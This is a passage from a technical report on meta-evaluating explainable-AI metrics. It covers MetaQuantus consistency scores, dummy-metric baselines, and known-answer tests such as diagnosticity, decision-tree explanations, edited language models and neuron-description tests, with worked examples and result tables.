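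- score reaction, 1 minus the mean p-value after disruptive changes
- score decline, the share of scores that got worse after disruptive changes.

The combined score, called meta-consistency or MC, is the mean of the four.

### A small case

Suppose a metric on which higher is better scores the gradient on five images:

| | Image 1 | Image 2 | Image 3 | Image 4 | Image 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
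| Original score | 0.60 | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.81 | 0.67 |
| After a minor change | 0.61 | 0.70 | 0.58 | 0.77 | 0.72 |
| After a disruptive change | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.12 | 0.45 | 0.26 |

The minor change moves the scores by +0.01, −0.02, +0.03, −0.04 and +0.05. The Wilcoxon test ranks these changes by size, from 1 to 5. The increases have ranks 1, 3 and 5, which sum to 9, and the decreases have ranks 2 and 4, which sum to 6. If a coin toss decided the direction of each change, 26 of the 32 possible outcomes would give rank sums at least as uneven. The p-value is therefore 26/32, and score stability is 0.81.

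All five scores fall after the disruptive change. Only two of the 32 possible combinations of rises and falls go all in one direction, so the p-value is 0.06 and the score reaction is 0.94.

Adding two more explanation methods gives 15 combinations of image and method. If the top two methods swap places on one image after the minor change and every other rank stays the same, rank stability is 13/15, or 0.87. If 12 of the 15 scores are worse after the disruptive change, score decline is 0.80. With the p-values from the gradient alone, MC is (0.81 + 0.94 + 0.87 + 0.80)/4, or about 0.85.

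With five images, the p-value can't go below 0.06, so the score reaction can't exceed 0.94 even for a perfect metric. Using more images would raise this limit without any change in the metric.

### Ten metrics on four datasets

Hedström and colleagues tested ten metrics, two from each of five families, leaving out the axiomatic metrics. Three of the ten were covered earlier in this report (Faithfulness Correlation, Pixel-Flipping and the Pointing Game). Of the other seven, Sparseness measures how unequally the attribution is shared among pixels, and Complexity measures the attribution's entropy, which is highest when every pixel gets the same amount. Relevance Mass Accuracy is the share of the total attribution that falls inside the mask. The Model Parameter Randomisation Test compares heatmaps before and after scrambling the weights, and Random Logit compares the heatmaps for two different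 classes. Max-Sensitivity and the Local Lipschitz Estimate both measure the largest change in a heatmap when the image changes slightly.

The datasets were 206 ImageNet photographs, 1,024 handwritten digits from MNIST, 1,024 pictures of clothing from Fashion-MNIST, and 384 digits pasted onto colour photographs (customised MNIST). The metrics scored three explanation methods on ImageNet and six on the other datasets. The table gives the mean MC over the input and model tests.

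| Family | Metric | ImageNet | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | Customised MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complexity | Sparseness | 0.636 | 0.558 | 0.536 | 0.616 |
| Complexity | Complexity | 0.562 | 0.521 | 0.516 | 0.541 |
| Faithfulness | Faithfulness Correlation | 0.480 | 0.540 | 0.530 | 0.562 |
| Faithfulness | Pixel-Flipping | 0.698 | 0.626 | 0.611 | 0.604 |
| Localisation | Pointing Game | 0.537 | 0.586 | 0.583 | 0.687 |
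| Localisation | Relevance Mass Accuracy | 0.580 | 0.552 | 0.538 | 0.621 |
| Randomisation | Random Logit | 0.604 | 0.666 | 0.689 | 0.713 |
| Randomisation | Model Parameter Randomisation Test | 0.697 | 0.583 | 0.570 | 0.657 |
| Robustness | Max-Sensitivity | 0.610 | 0.649 | 0.639 | 0.637 |
| Robustness | Local Lipschitz Estimate | 0.615 | 0.741 | 0.710 | 0.697 |

For Pixel-Flipping on Fashion-MNIST, the table uses the mean of the two test scores, 0.573 and 0.649, because the published average of 0.530 does not match them.

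No metric scores close to 1. Pixel-Flipping scores higher than Faithfulness Correlation, and Sparseness higher than Complexity, on all four datasets. The Local Lipschitz Estimate also leads its family on every dataset, but by only 0.005 on ImageNet. In the localisation and randomisation families, the metric that scores higher on ImageNet scores lower on each of the three smaller datasets, so a user who chose from the ImageNet results alone would choose the worse metric for those three.

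Hedström and colleagues found the highest scores overall in the robustness and randomisation families. They suggest this may be because these metrics already include some randomness, such as taking the largest change over several noisy copies of an image. They also advise against choosing a family by its MC. Faithfulness metrics score poorly on rank stability, but they measure how the explanation relates to the model's behaviour, which a simple sparseness calculation cannot do.

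A further check compared four localisation metrics on a convolutional network (ResNet-18) and two transformers. Each metric had similar strengths and weaknesses on all three networks, and the Pointing Game performed poorly on every one. The check used only two explanation methods, so it is modest evidence that the results carry over between architectures.

### Why localisation metrics react weakly

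In two tests of destructive changes on MNIST, the score of the Pointing Game, a localisation metric, fell for only 11% of heatmaps in one test and for none in the other. Localisation scores should fall more readily than this, because destroying the image or the weights ought to scatter the attribution, and a scattered heatmap should miss the object.

Hedström and colleagues attribute this to the size of the masks. If the box around the object fills much of the picture, a heatmap can score well wherever its brightest pixel lands. *On the Effectiveness of Methods and Metrics for Explainable AI* (Klotz, Burgert and Demir, 2025) works out the extreme case for satellite and aerial images. When a single type of land, such as forest, covers the whole picture, the mask includes every pixel. Top-K Intersection, which measures the share of the $K$ highest-ranked pixels that lie inside the mask, then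 equals 1 for any heatmap. No disturbance can change that score, so both measures of reactivity are 0.

The results on customised MNIST partly support this explanation. The boxes there cover 25% of the image, compared with about 35% on average for ordinary MNIST. The Pointing Game's score decline rises to 0.53 in one test but stays at 0.001 in the other.

Mask size can't explain that second figure. If the brightest pixel had moved at random, a box covering a quarter of the image would have missed it three times out of four, and most heatmaps that originally scored 1 would have scored lower. Either the brightest pixel stayed inside the box after the disturbance or it was outside to begin with. The published scores don't show which, so a user who gets a result like this should look at some of the disturbed heatmaps before blaming the mask.

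### What a score of 0.5 means

To check that MetaQuantus catches bad metrics, Hedström and colleagues built two dummy metrics that ignore the image, the network and the heatmap. The first returns the same list of random scores every time, so it scores 1 on both stability measures and 0 on both reactivity measures, which gives an MC of 0.5. The second returns new random scores each time, drawn from a different distribution after the disturbance. It scores nearly 1 on score reaction but poorly on the other three measures, and its MC is about 0.31. A test of stability alone would miss the constant dummy, and Hedström and colleagues conclude that a full assessment needs both stability and reactivity, although score decline is 0 for both dummies.

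The dummies also show that MC doesn't start from zero. The rest of this comparison is an inference from the published formulas and tables, not a result Hedström and colleagues report.

Their random dummy is unusually easy to detect because its scores after a disturbance are always higher than before, so they never count as a decline. A more ordinary random metric would draw from the same distribution every time. Its p-values would average 0.5, so score stability and score reaction would both be 0.5. About half its scores would get worse by chance, so score decline would also be 0.5. With $L$ explanation methods, each would keep its rank with probability $1/L$, or 0.33 for three methods. The metric's MC would be 0.46, close to the 0.480 that Faithfulness Correlation gets on ImageNet.

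| Metric, with three explanation methods | Score stability | Rank stability | Score reaction | Score decline | MC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant dummy | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.50 |
| Ordinary random metric (expected) | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| Faithfulness Correlation, ImageNet | 0.51 | 0.34 | 0.57 | 0.51 | 0.48 |
| Pixel-Flipping, ImageNet | 0.52 | 0.71 | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.70 |

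All four of Faithfulness Correlation's numbers are near those of a random number generator, so the tests give almost no evidence that it responds to anything with these settings on these photographs. It does better on MNIST, with a score reaction of about 0.90, so these results don't show that the metric fails in general. But its rank stability on MNIST is only 0.19, close to the 0.17 expected by chance with six explanation methods.

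The instability probably comes from the metric itself, not the disturbance. Faithfulness Correlation removes random sets of pixels, and in this benchmark both faithfulness metrics filled removed pixels with random values. Minor noise in the image and in the weights also produces almost the same rank stability (0.190 for both with Faithfulness Correlation on MNIST, and 0.299 and 0.294 with Pixel-Flipping). Eiras-Franco, Hedström and Höhne (2025) also say in *Evaluate with the Inverse* that Faithfulness Correlation results often vary widely between runs on the same input. Running the metric twice on the same images with no disturbance would show whether the ranks change as much.

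MC also depends on the number of explanation methods, because going from four methods to two raises chance-level rank stability from 0.25 to 0.50, which adds about 0.06 to MC. Hedström and colleagues varied the set of methods on the three smaller datasets and concluded that this had limited influence on the scores. However, 0.06 is larger than some of the gaps between metrics in the benchmark, so MC scores are comparable only when they come from the same number of methods. For the same reason, Pixel-Flipping's rise in rank stability from 0.30 on MNIST to 0.71 on ImageNet is less impressive than it looks. As a share of the distance from chance to perfect stability, it goes from 0.16 to 0.57.

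### A metric that ignores the heatmap

The constant and random dummies are easy to reject. A dummy that returns the network's confidence in the class it originally predicted, without using the heatmap, would be harder for MetaQuantus to reject.

After a disruptive change, the network predicts a different class, so its confidence in the original one falls on nearly every image. Score reaction and score decline are therefore both close to 1. All the explanation methods get the same score on any given image, so if the software breaks ties consistently, their ranks never change and rank stability is 1. If minor noise is as likely to raise confidence as to lower it, score stability is about 0.5 and MC is about 0.88. Even if score stability were 0, MC would be about 0.75, slightly above the best average in the benchmark, 0.741.

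As in this example, real metrics depend partly on the network's output. The deletion curve records the network's confidence in the original class as pixels are removed. When a disturbance changes that confidence, the area under the curve changes too, even if the heatmap is random. Pixel-Flipping's high score reaction is therefore expected from the change in the network's output alone, so it is weak evidence that the metric can distinguish a good heatmap from a bad one.

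### Where the p-value misleads

Score stability is meant to measure whether scores stay about the same after a minor change. But the Wilcoxon test detects only a shift in one direction, so its p-value gives little information about how far individual scores have moved.

If minor noise moves the scores at random, with rises and falls equally likely, the p-values will be spread roughly evenly between 0 and 1 and average about 0.5, whether the typical movement is 0.0001 or 0.3. The faithfulness metrics fit this pattern. Their score stability is between 0.45 and 0.57 on every dataset and in both tests, even though their rankings are among the least stable in the benchmark.

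The opposite error occurs when scores barely move but all move the same way. On MNIST, the Complexity metric has a score stability of 0.009 in one test, among the worst values in the benchmark, even though every explanation method keeps its rank on every image. With 1,024 images, adding one millionth to each score would produce a p-value near 0. Such a shift is harmless to anyone using the metric to choose between explanation methods.

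Score stability and score reaction also depend on the number of images. If 60% of scores rise and 40% fall, by similar amounts, the p-value is typically about 0.2 with 50 images, about 0.01 with 200, and less than one in a million with 1,000. Adding images therefore lowers score stability and raises score reaction even though the metric behaves the same way. This could explain part of why Faithfulness Correlation's score reaction differs between the 206 ImageNet photographs and the 1,024 digits.

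A more useful measure of stability would compare the typical change in a score with the typical gap between explanation methods. If noise changes scores by 0.01 and the methods differ by 0.2, the metric is stable enough to choose between them. It is not stable enough if the methods differ by only 0.005, regardless of the p-value.

Another weakness of score reaction is that it counts changes in either direction. In one test on ImageNet, Max-Sensitivity gets a perfect score reaction of 1.000 but a score decline of only 0.023. Its scores changed consistently, but it rated nearly all the heatmaps at least as good after the disturbance as before. Averaging the two numbers still gives the metric about 0.51 for reactivity.

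### Should a faithful explanation score worse on a wrecked network?

Max-Sensitivity may still be a valid metric if its score improves after a network's weights are scrambled. Scrambling could make the heatmaps less sensitive to small changes in the image, and a valid robustness metric would then show an improvement. Similarly, a wrecked network's heatmap might be just as sparse as the original. It is an assumption that every kind of quality must fall after a disruptive change.

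This assumption is doubtful even for faithfulness, because MetaQuantus recomputes the heatmap after each disturbance, and the new heatmap may well be faithful to the new network.

In a linear classifier, the score for each class is a weighted sum of the pixel values. Removing a set of pixels by replacing them with zero lowers the score by the sum of each pixel's weight times its value. Input times gradient gives those pixels the same total attribution. Faithfulness Correlation compares the drop in score with the total attribution, and because the two are equal for every set of pixels, the correlation is 1.

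Scrambling the weights changes the class scores completely, but each score is still a weighted sum, so the correlation for the new heatmap is also 1. This result is correct, because input times gradient describes both networks perfectly. MetaQuantus would still count it as a failure to react, with a score reaction and a score decline of 0. With perfect stability, the MC for this explanation method would be 0.5, the same as the constant dummy's.

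Real image classifiers are not linear, and explanation methods may do worse on scrambled networks. But checking whether they do would require a valid faithfulness metric, which the test was supposed to help find. Hedström and colleagues partly recognise this difficulty. They justify expecting a decline by assuming an ideal metric and explanation methods whose true quality is already close to its maximum, and they add that this may not hold in practice. They do not expect score decline to reach 1 for real metrics.

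They also warn that a reliable metric is not necessarily a valid one, that others could misuse or misread their tests, and that results apply only to the experiment that produced them. Conversely, the linear classifier shows that a metric can fail the reactivity test because it gives correct answers.

This problem affects the stability tests less. If noise of 0.001 reorders the explanation methods on most images, a ranking from a single image is of little use. Low rank stability is therefore the most useful warning from MetaQuantus. Low reactivity needs to be explained before it can justify rejecting a metric.

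### Tuning Faithfulness Correlation

Because MC gives a metric a single score, researchers can also choose the metric's settings to maximise it. Hedström and colleagues tried this with Faithfulness Correlation on ImageNet, computing MC for 12 settings and averaging each over three runs. The settings combined three replacement values (black, uniform random values and the mean) with four sizes for the random sets of pixels (28, 52, 102 and 128).

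Hedström and colleagues recommend the mean with sets of 102 pixels, which ranked first, although all 12 settings had similar scores. They contrast this similarity with earlier studies in which changing the settings of a faithfulness metric made a large difference, and they suggest that MC gives a more comprehensive picture of performance.

The winning setting may not be better than the other 11, since one of the 12 would come first even if all were equally good. In the main benchmark, the standard deviation of Faithfulness Correlation's MC on ImageNet was 0.08, so small differences between settings could easily be noise. Before relying on the winning setting, a researcher would need to repeat the search on new images and see whether it won again.

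The range of set sizes was also narrow, from 0.06% to 0.26% of the pixels in a 224-by-224 photograph. Removing so little will often leave the network's output almost unchanged, and the correlation then depends mostly on noise. Klotz and colleagues describe the same problem in satellite images, where fields and forests repeat the same texture over a wide area. Removing a few pixels hardly affects the prediction, and the correlation can become numerically unstable even when the heatmap is faithful. Sets covering 5% or 20% of the photograph, or whole segments like those Gevaert and colleagues removed, would have been a stronger test of whether size matters.

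The 12 settings may also differ in which explanation method they rank best, despite their similar MC scores. MC measures only whether each setting keeps its own ranking under noise, so two settings with the same MC can rank the methods in opposite orders.

The same gap affects another use that Hedström and colleagues propose for MetaQuantus. They correlated the four-number profiles of different metrics and found that profiles were more similar within a family of metrics than between families. They contrast this with the low agreement between faithfulness metrics reported by Tomsett and colleagues and by Gevaert and colleagues. But two metrics can respond to noise and destruction in similar ways without measuring the same quality or giving the best score to the same explanation method. The correlations also varied widely within each group, and Hedström and colleagues call for more research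 before drawing conclusions.

### MetaQuantus in later work

In 2025, Klotz and colleagues used MetaQuantus to choose metrics for evaluating explanations of satellite and aerial image classifiers. They applied ten metrics from the same five families to five explanation methods on three datasets. They generated heatmaps, scored them, used MetaQuantus to find the most reliable metrics, and then chose an explanation method using only those. Robustness and randomisation metrics were more stable than the others, as Hedström and colleagues had found on ordinary images.

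Klotz and colleagues also examined whether each metric's assumptions make sense for their images, which MetaQuantus cannot do. In one image, forest covers nearly the whole scene. Occlusion highlights the forest evenly and gets a Sparseness score of 0.08, while layer-wise relevance propagation concentrates on one small area and gets 0.47. Sparseness therefore ranks the second heatmap higher, although they consider it misleading because the evidence for forest is everywhere. The metric could produce this ranking consistently under any amount of minor noise, and it was the more reliable of the two complexity metrics in the original benchmark.

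Their checks found a similar problem with black as a replacement value. Covering part of a field with a black rectangle raised a network's confidence in the class "farmland" from 0.90 to 0.99. Any metric that removes pixels by blackening them would therefore treat the covered farmland as evidence against farmland. A person can spot this fault quickly by looking at a few altered images, but could not tell from an MC score what was wrong.

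Researchers face a similar choice of metrics when the explanation is a written description of what a single neuron responds to. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) found that papers on such descriptions often use different metrics without a theoretical justification, and it also uses meta-evaluation to compare the metrics.

Eiras-Franco and colleagues, two of whom also worked on MetaQuantus, used MC to argue for a change to existing metrics. Their Quality Gap Estimate scores a heatmap, reverses the order of its attributions, scores the reversed version, and subtracts:

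$$\text{QGE} = \Psi(e) - \Psi(e^{\text{inv}})$$

Here $\Psi$ is any metric, $e$ is the heatmap and $e^{\text{inv}}$ is the reversed heatmap. For example, attributions of 0.1, −0.1, 9 and 4 become 4, 9, −0.1 and 0.1, so the most important feature becomes the least important. A large gap means the order of the features matters, and a gap near zero means the heatmap is no better than its opposite. The method doubles the computation because the metric has to run twice.

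The more common practice is to subtract the score of a random heatmap. Subtracting the reversed heatmap's score instead raised Pixel-Flipping's MC from 0.579 to 0.801 on one of two datasets, mainly because scores declined more consistently after disruptive changes. The MC of the two localisation metrics tested on the same dataset changed by no more than 0.002. Some of Pixel-Flipping's gain may come from removing a source of noise, since a random heatmap gives a different score each time and the reversed heatmap doesn't.

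The subtraction also lowers MC from about 0.88 to 0.5 for the metric that depends only on the network's confidence. That metric gives a heatmap and its reverse the same score, so the gap is always zero. A high MC after the subtraction is therefore better evidence than a high MC before it that a metric responds to the heatmap.

But the subtraction can change which explanation scores higher. Eiras-Franco and colleagues tested this on a small dataset with ten features, where they could score all 3,628,800 possible orderings. The Quality Gap Estimate ranked about 85% of pairs of orderings the same way as the original metric and reversed the rest. For the reversed pairs, the higher MC is evidence that the new ranking is more reliable, but not that it is correct. Checking correctness would require a case where the better explanation is already known.

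## Choosing a metric by whether it recovers a known answer

Nobody knows the correct explanation for an ordinary image classifier, but researchers can build cases where they do know it, or where they at least know that one explanation is better than another. If a metric scores the better explanation higher in those cases, that is a reason to use it on networks where nobody knows the answer.

A researcher can build a case with a known answer by explaining a model simple enough to read, by pairing an ordinary explanation with one that is almost certainly worse, or by damaging a correct explanation in a way that should lower its score. All three methods check the metric against information that doesn't come from the metric, whereas agreement tests and MetaQuantus only compare scores with other scores.

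### Faithfulness metrics on a decision tree

A decision tree predicts through a series of yes-or-no checks, each on one feature, such as whether a certain pixel is brighter than some threshold. Anyone can follow an image's path through the tree and list the pixels checked along the way. *A comprehensive study on fidelity metrics for XAI* (Miró-Nicolau, Jaume-i-Capó and Moyà-Alcover, 2024) used such trees to test four faithfulness metrics.

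They trained one tree on each of two synthetic datasets, using 50,000 images for training and 2,000 for testing in each. The images are 128 by 128 pixels and contain circles, squares and crosses of random size and position, on a plain black background in one dataset and a textured one in the other. Each tree has to predict a number calculated from how many of each shape the image contains.

To explain a decision tree's prediction, Miró-Nicolau and colleagues gave an attribution to every pixel tested on the image's path through the tree and zero to all the others. The more the question about a pixel reduces impurity (how mixed the training labels are at a given point in the tree), the larger that pixel's attribution. They treat this explanation as perfect because it comes from the tree itself, so they expect a correct metric to give it a perfect score.

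| Metric | Perfect score | Black background | Textured background |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness Correlation | 1 | 0.787 | 0.298 |
| Faithfulness Estimate (one feature at a time) | 1 | 0.775 | 0.487 |
| Region Perturbation (average drop in output) | 1 | 0.219 | 0.233 |
| Infidelity | 0 | 5.99 | 86,300,000 |

Miró-Nicolau and colleagues conclude that none of the four metrics is reliable enough for real use. They describe all four as worse on textures, although Region Perturbation rose slightly. They blame much of the decline on out-of-distribution inputs, because a blackened patch blends into a black background but stands out against a texture.

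However, expecting a perfect score is too strict. The path shows which pixels the tree checked, but impurity measures how well each check sorted the training images, not how much a pixel matters to the prediction for one image. Suppose a tree checks pixel A first, and A gets a large attribution because this check sorts the training images well. The tree then checks pixel B if A is bright and pixel C if A is dark. For an image in which all three are bright, the prediction is 1. Blackening A leaves the prediction at 1, because the tree then checks C, which is also bright. Blackening B lowers the prediction to 0.5. The attribution ranks A above B even though only B changes the output by itself, so a faithfulness metric should give this explanation a lower score. People can dispute the correct attribution even for a model this simple, because criteria of faithfulness rest on different interpretations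 of what an explanation means, as Shanklin and colleagues argue.

Region Perturbation probably could not have reached 1 with any explanation, because a score of 1 requires the output to fall by 1 on average. The label is a sum of three terms with maximum values of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/6, so it never exceeds 0.92. If the shape counts are scaled to lie between 0 and 1, the label also never falls below 0. In that case, the output of a tree that predicts averages of training labels stays between 0 and 0.92, so it cannot fall by 1.

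The change in a metric's score between the two datasets is better evidence than its distance from a perfect score, because the attributions were generated the same way for both. Faithfulness Correlation and Faithfulness Estimate perform almost equally well on black backgrounds, but Faithfulness Estimate does much better on textures, so testing only on black backgrounds would have given no reason to prefer it.

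### Stability metrics on perfect and random heatmaps

In a companion study, Miró-Nicolau, Jaume-i-Capó and Moyà-Alcover (2024), in *Meta-evaluating stability measures*, tested two robustness metrics. Max-Sensitivity is the largest distance between the original heatmap and those of slightly noisy copies of the input:

$$\text{Max-Sensitivity} = \max_{\|x' - x\| \le r} \|\Phi(x') - \Phi(x)\|$$

Here $\Phi(x)$ is the heatmap for input $x$, and $r$ limits the size of the noise. Avg-Sensitivity takes the mean distance instead. Lower scores are better for both. Gevaert and colleagues set $r$ to 0.1, used 50 noisy copies, and scaled each heatmap to length 1 so they could compare explanation methods.

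The study has two tests. The Perfect Explanation Test uses heatmaps from a decision tree, for which both metrics should return 0. The Random Output Test replaces each heatmap with random numbers from a normal distribution and each prediction with a random number between 0 and 1. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues expect a score of 1 here because nothing about this system is stable.

| Metric | Perfect explanations (expected 0) | Random explanations (expected 1) |
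|---|---|---|
| Max-Sensitivity | 0.000 | 0.011 |
| Avg-Sensitivity | 0.000 | 0.010 |

The paper concludes that both metrics pass the first test but clearly fail the second, because they score random heatmaps so close to 0 that the heatmaps look almost perfectly stable.

Scaling may explain the failure. The formula has no fixed maximum, so there is no particular reason to expect a score of 1. Two independent random heatmaps of 16,384 pixels, with values drawn as in this test, are about 181 apart (the square root of 2 × 16,384), or about 1.41 apart after scaling each to length 1. Neither figure is near 0.011, but dividing 181 by the number of pixels gives 0.011, so a rescaling step in the code could explain the result. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues instead attribute the failure to the metrics' use of only those noisy copies whose predictions are close to the original. But their formula limits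 the difference between inputs, not predictions, and so does the definition that Saifullah and colleagues give.

Both metrics also correctly scored the random heatmaps as less stable than the tree's. The test shows that 0.011 shouldn't be read as "stable" without knowing the scale, but it doesn't show that the metrics would fail to rank two explanation methods. The first test is also weak, because if the noise leaves an image's path through the tree unchanged, its heatmap stays the same and any distance measure gives 0.

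### Diagnosticity

Comparing two explanations avoids the question of what a perfect score should be. Chan, Kong and Liang (2022), in *A Comparative Study of Faithfulness Metrics for Model Interpretability Methods*, define the diagnosticity of a metric $F$ as the probability that it scores the better of two explanations higher:

$$D(F) = P(u \succ_F v \mid u \succ v)$$

Here $u \succ v$ means that explanation $u$ is more faithful than $v$, and $u \succ_F v$ means that the metric rates $u$ as more faithful. To estimate this probability, a researcher collects pairs with a known winner and counts how often the metric picks it. For example, a metric on which higher is better might score ten pairs like this:

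| Pair | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better explanation | 0.62 | 0.55 | 0.48 | 0.71 | 0.39 | 0.66 | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.35 | 0.69 |
| Worse explanation | 0.31 | 0.40 | 0.52 | 0.22 | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.29 | 0.41 | 0.33 |

The metric picks the better explanation in seven of the ten pairs (all except pairs 3, 7 and 9), so its diagnosticity is 0.7. Ten pairs are too few to conclude much, since random guessing would get seven or more right 17% of the time.

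Suppose the same metric returns only "faithful" for scores above 0.6 and "unfaithful" otherwise. It rates the better explanation higher in pairs 1, 4, 6 and 10 and ties on the other six. The definition gives no credit for ties, so diagnosticity falls to 0.4, although the metric never rates the worse explanation higher. Giving half credit for ties would bring it back to 0.7. A diagnosticity below 0.5 can therefore mean either that a metric is usually wrong or that it usually produces ties.

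Chan and colleagues built pairs in which the better explanation was known by pairing an explanation from a real method, such as Integrated Gradients, with random scores for the same words. They built 8,000 pairs for each combination of three text datasets and two classifiers, BERT and a smaller convolutional network (CNN), and tested six metrics. Comprehensiveness removes the top-ranked 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of words and averages the drops in the model's output, while sufficiency keeps only those words. Monotonicity and the correlation metric correlate attributions with the model's outputs as words are added or removed. The decision-flip metrics are based on how many words must be removed before the predicted class changes, or whether removing the top word changes it.

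| Metric | Diagnosticity, BERT | Diagnosticity, CNN | Model runs per explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness | 76.7% | 75.5% | 5 |
| Sufficiency | 73.6% | 75.1% | 5 |
| Monotonicity | 73.3% | 74.9% | 87 |
| Correlation | 66.9% | 71.0% | 87 |
| Decision flip, share of words | 67.6% | 64.0% | 39 |
| Decision flip, top word only | 8.1% | 10.5% | 1 |

Chan and colleagues recommend comprehensiveness and sufficiency. Their main advantage over monotonicity is that they take less computation, since monotonicity and comprehensiveness each had the highest diagnosticity in three of the six combinations of dataset and classifier. The top-word metric has low diagnosticity mainly because it often gives two explanations the same score, since removing one word rarely changes the predicted class.

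Monotonicity did well in Chan and colleagues' study but failed to separate explanation methods in Saifullah and colleagues' study. Chan and colleagues computed it as a correlation, while Saifullah and colleagues scored it as 1 or 0. This difference in scoring probably explains much of the contrast, although the two studies also used different models and data.

The test assumes that real explanations are better than random ones. Chan and colleagues argue that this is very likely because the explanation methods, unlike the random scores, use the model's behaviour. They also show that if a share $\varepsilon$ of the pairs has the wrong winner, measured diagnosticity is off by at most $\varepsilon$, because only those pairs can be miscounted. But they don't measure $\varepsilon$. If it were 5%, the possible error would exceed the gap between the best three metrics for either classifier.

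Telling an explanation apart from random scores is also easy. Choosing between Integrated Gradients and occlusion requires a metric that can separate two reasonable explanations, and a diagnosticity of 77% against random scores doesn't show that comprehensiveness can do that.

### Edited language models

When a language model explains its answers in ordinary sentences, random text can't serve as the worse explanation, because any metric could score it low just for being nonsense. Zaman and Srivastava (2025) solve this problem in *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics* by editing what the model treats as true.

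One test uses two copies of a model, one edited to encode Berlin as the capital of France and the other to encode London. Both copies should answer "no" when asked whether Paris is the capital, but for different reasons. The explanation "because Berlin is the capital of France" is faithful to the first copy and unfaithful to the second. A metric evaluating explanations of the first copy should therefore score the Berlin explanation above the London one, even though both are fluent and support the same answer.

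Zaman and Srivastava edited the models by adding the new facts to the prompt and wrote the explanations to match the edits. They tested seven metrics on Qwen 2.5 (7 billion parameters) and Gemma 2 (9 billion). Four of the metrics alter the reasoning a model writes before its answer and measure how much the answer's probability changes. They cut the reasoning short (Early Answering), replace it with dots (Filler Tokens), insert errors (Adding Mistakes) or reword it (Paraphrasing). A faithful explanation should produce a large change under the first three and a small one under Paraphrasing. CC-SHAP compares the input words that matter for the answer with those that matter for the explanation. The table gives diagnosticity on two of the four tasks.

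| Metric | Fact-checking, Qwen | Fact-checking, Gemma | Object counting, Qwen | Object counting, Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrasing | 0.561 | 0.563 | 0.609 | 0.581 |
| CC-SHAP (reasoning before the answer) | 0.559 | 0.598 | 0.539 | 0.506 |
| Early Answering | 0.752 | 0.416 | 0.468 | 0.286 |
| Filler Tokens | 0.824 | 0.280 | 0.432 | 0.266 |
| Adding Mistakes | 0.493 | 0.405 | 0.579 | 0.417 |
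| Simulatability | 0.013 | 0.077 | 0.011 | 0.011 |
| Counterfactual Edits | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |

Simulatability checks whether an explanation helps a second model predict the first one's answer, and Counterfactual Edits checks whether the explanation mentions an inserted word that changed the answer. Both metrics give only a few possible scores, so ties account for much of their poor result.

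No metric was significantly better than 0.5 on every task and model. Paraphrasing came closest, scoring above 0.5 in all eight measurements, but the difference was statistically significant in only five, and its highest score was 0.609. Filler Tokens identified the right explanation 82% of the time for Qwen on fact-checking but only 28% of the time for Gemma. A researcher who tested it on Qwen and then used it on Gemma would have chosen the wrong explanation in most cases.

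These results depend on whether the edits worked, so Zaman and Srivastava tested whether each edited model assigned a higher probability to the explanation that matched its edit. The models nearly always did on fact-checking. On a third task, which used analogies between cities and countries, they did so less than half the time, perhaps because the edits contradicted such well-known facts. The explanation labeled as faithful in those pairs may not be faithful, so CC-SHAP's scores of 0.939 for Gemma and 0.318 for Qwen on that task are weak evidence of how well CC-SHAP measures faithfulness.

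### Damaged descriptions of neurons

A researcher who has one correct explanation can make worse ones by degrading it in a known way. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, by Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, does this with short descriptions of single neurons, such as "pets" for a neuron that responds to pictures of pets. A metric for such descriptions compares two lists: how strongly the neuron responds to each input, and whether each input fits the description.

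Suppose a neuron responds only to pets, and the test images show a dog, a cat, another dog, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. Recall is the share of activating inputs that fit a description of the neuron. Precision is the share of inputs fitting the description that activate the neuron. Intersection over union (IoU) is the number of inputs that both activate the neuron and fit the description, divided by the number that do at least one.

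| Description | Recall | Precision | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| cat | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |
| pet (correct) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The correct description here is "pet". Recall scores "animal", which is too broad, as highly as "pet", and precision does the same for "dog" and "cat", which are too narrow. Only IoU scores "pet" higher than all three alternatives.

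Oikarinen and colleagues turn this into two general tests. The missing-labels test removes a random half of the inputs that fit the description, which makes the description too narrow. The extra-labels test adds random inputs until the number that fit has doubled, which makes the description too broad. The score should fall in both tests, and a metric passes if its score, on a scale from 0 to 1, falls by more than 0.001 for over 90% of neurons. They require this both for neurons in real vision and language models and for simulated neurons that match a concept perfectly.

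Only five of the 18 metrics passed: IoU, F1-score, Pearson correlation, cosine similarity and the area under the precision-recall curve. The table gives the share of real neurons for which the score fell.

| Metric | Missing labels | Extra labels |
|---|---|---|
| Pearson correlation | 99.4% | 99.9% |
| IoU | 93.6% | 99.8% |
| Recall | 98.7% | 0.0% |
| Precision | 45.7% | 99.8% |
| Accuracy | 23.8% | 70.4% |

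Most failures come from concepts that appear in few inputs. Suppose a neuron responds to 100 inputs out of 100,000 and the description fits exactly those. Wrongly adding the label to 100 other inputs lowers accuracy only from 1 to 0.999, because the remaining 99,800 inputs still match, but it lowers IoU from 1 to 0.5.

The tests work even when the starting description is imperfect. If the description of the pet neuron were "animal", removing a random half of the animals would lower recall and leave precision about the same, so the damaged description would still be worse. The tests can therefore be used on neurons inside a network, where the best available description is only approximate. Oikarinen and colleagues present passing the tests as necessary but not sufficient for a metric to be reliable.

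Another test used neurons whose function was already known, such as those in a classifier's last layer, where each neuron stands for one class. Each metric scored correct and incorrect descriptions and was graded on how well it ranked the correct ones above the others, with 1 as a perfect result. Pearson correlation did best, with 0.877. Precision, which failed the missing-labels test, got 0.804, almost the same as the 0.814 for IoU, which passed. This is probably because most wrong descriptions here name a different class, which precision can detect. Its weakness matters when the candidates include descriptions that are too narrow.

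### Choosing a setting by the same test

All these tests can also compare different settings of a single metric. The researcher runs the metric on the known cases with each candidate setting and keeps the setting that recovers the answer most often. The researcher then needs to check the result on cases that were not used to choose the setting.

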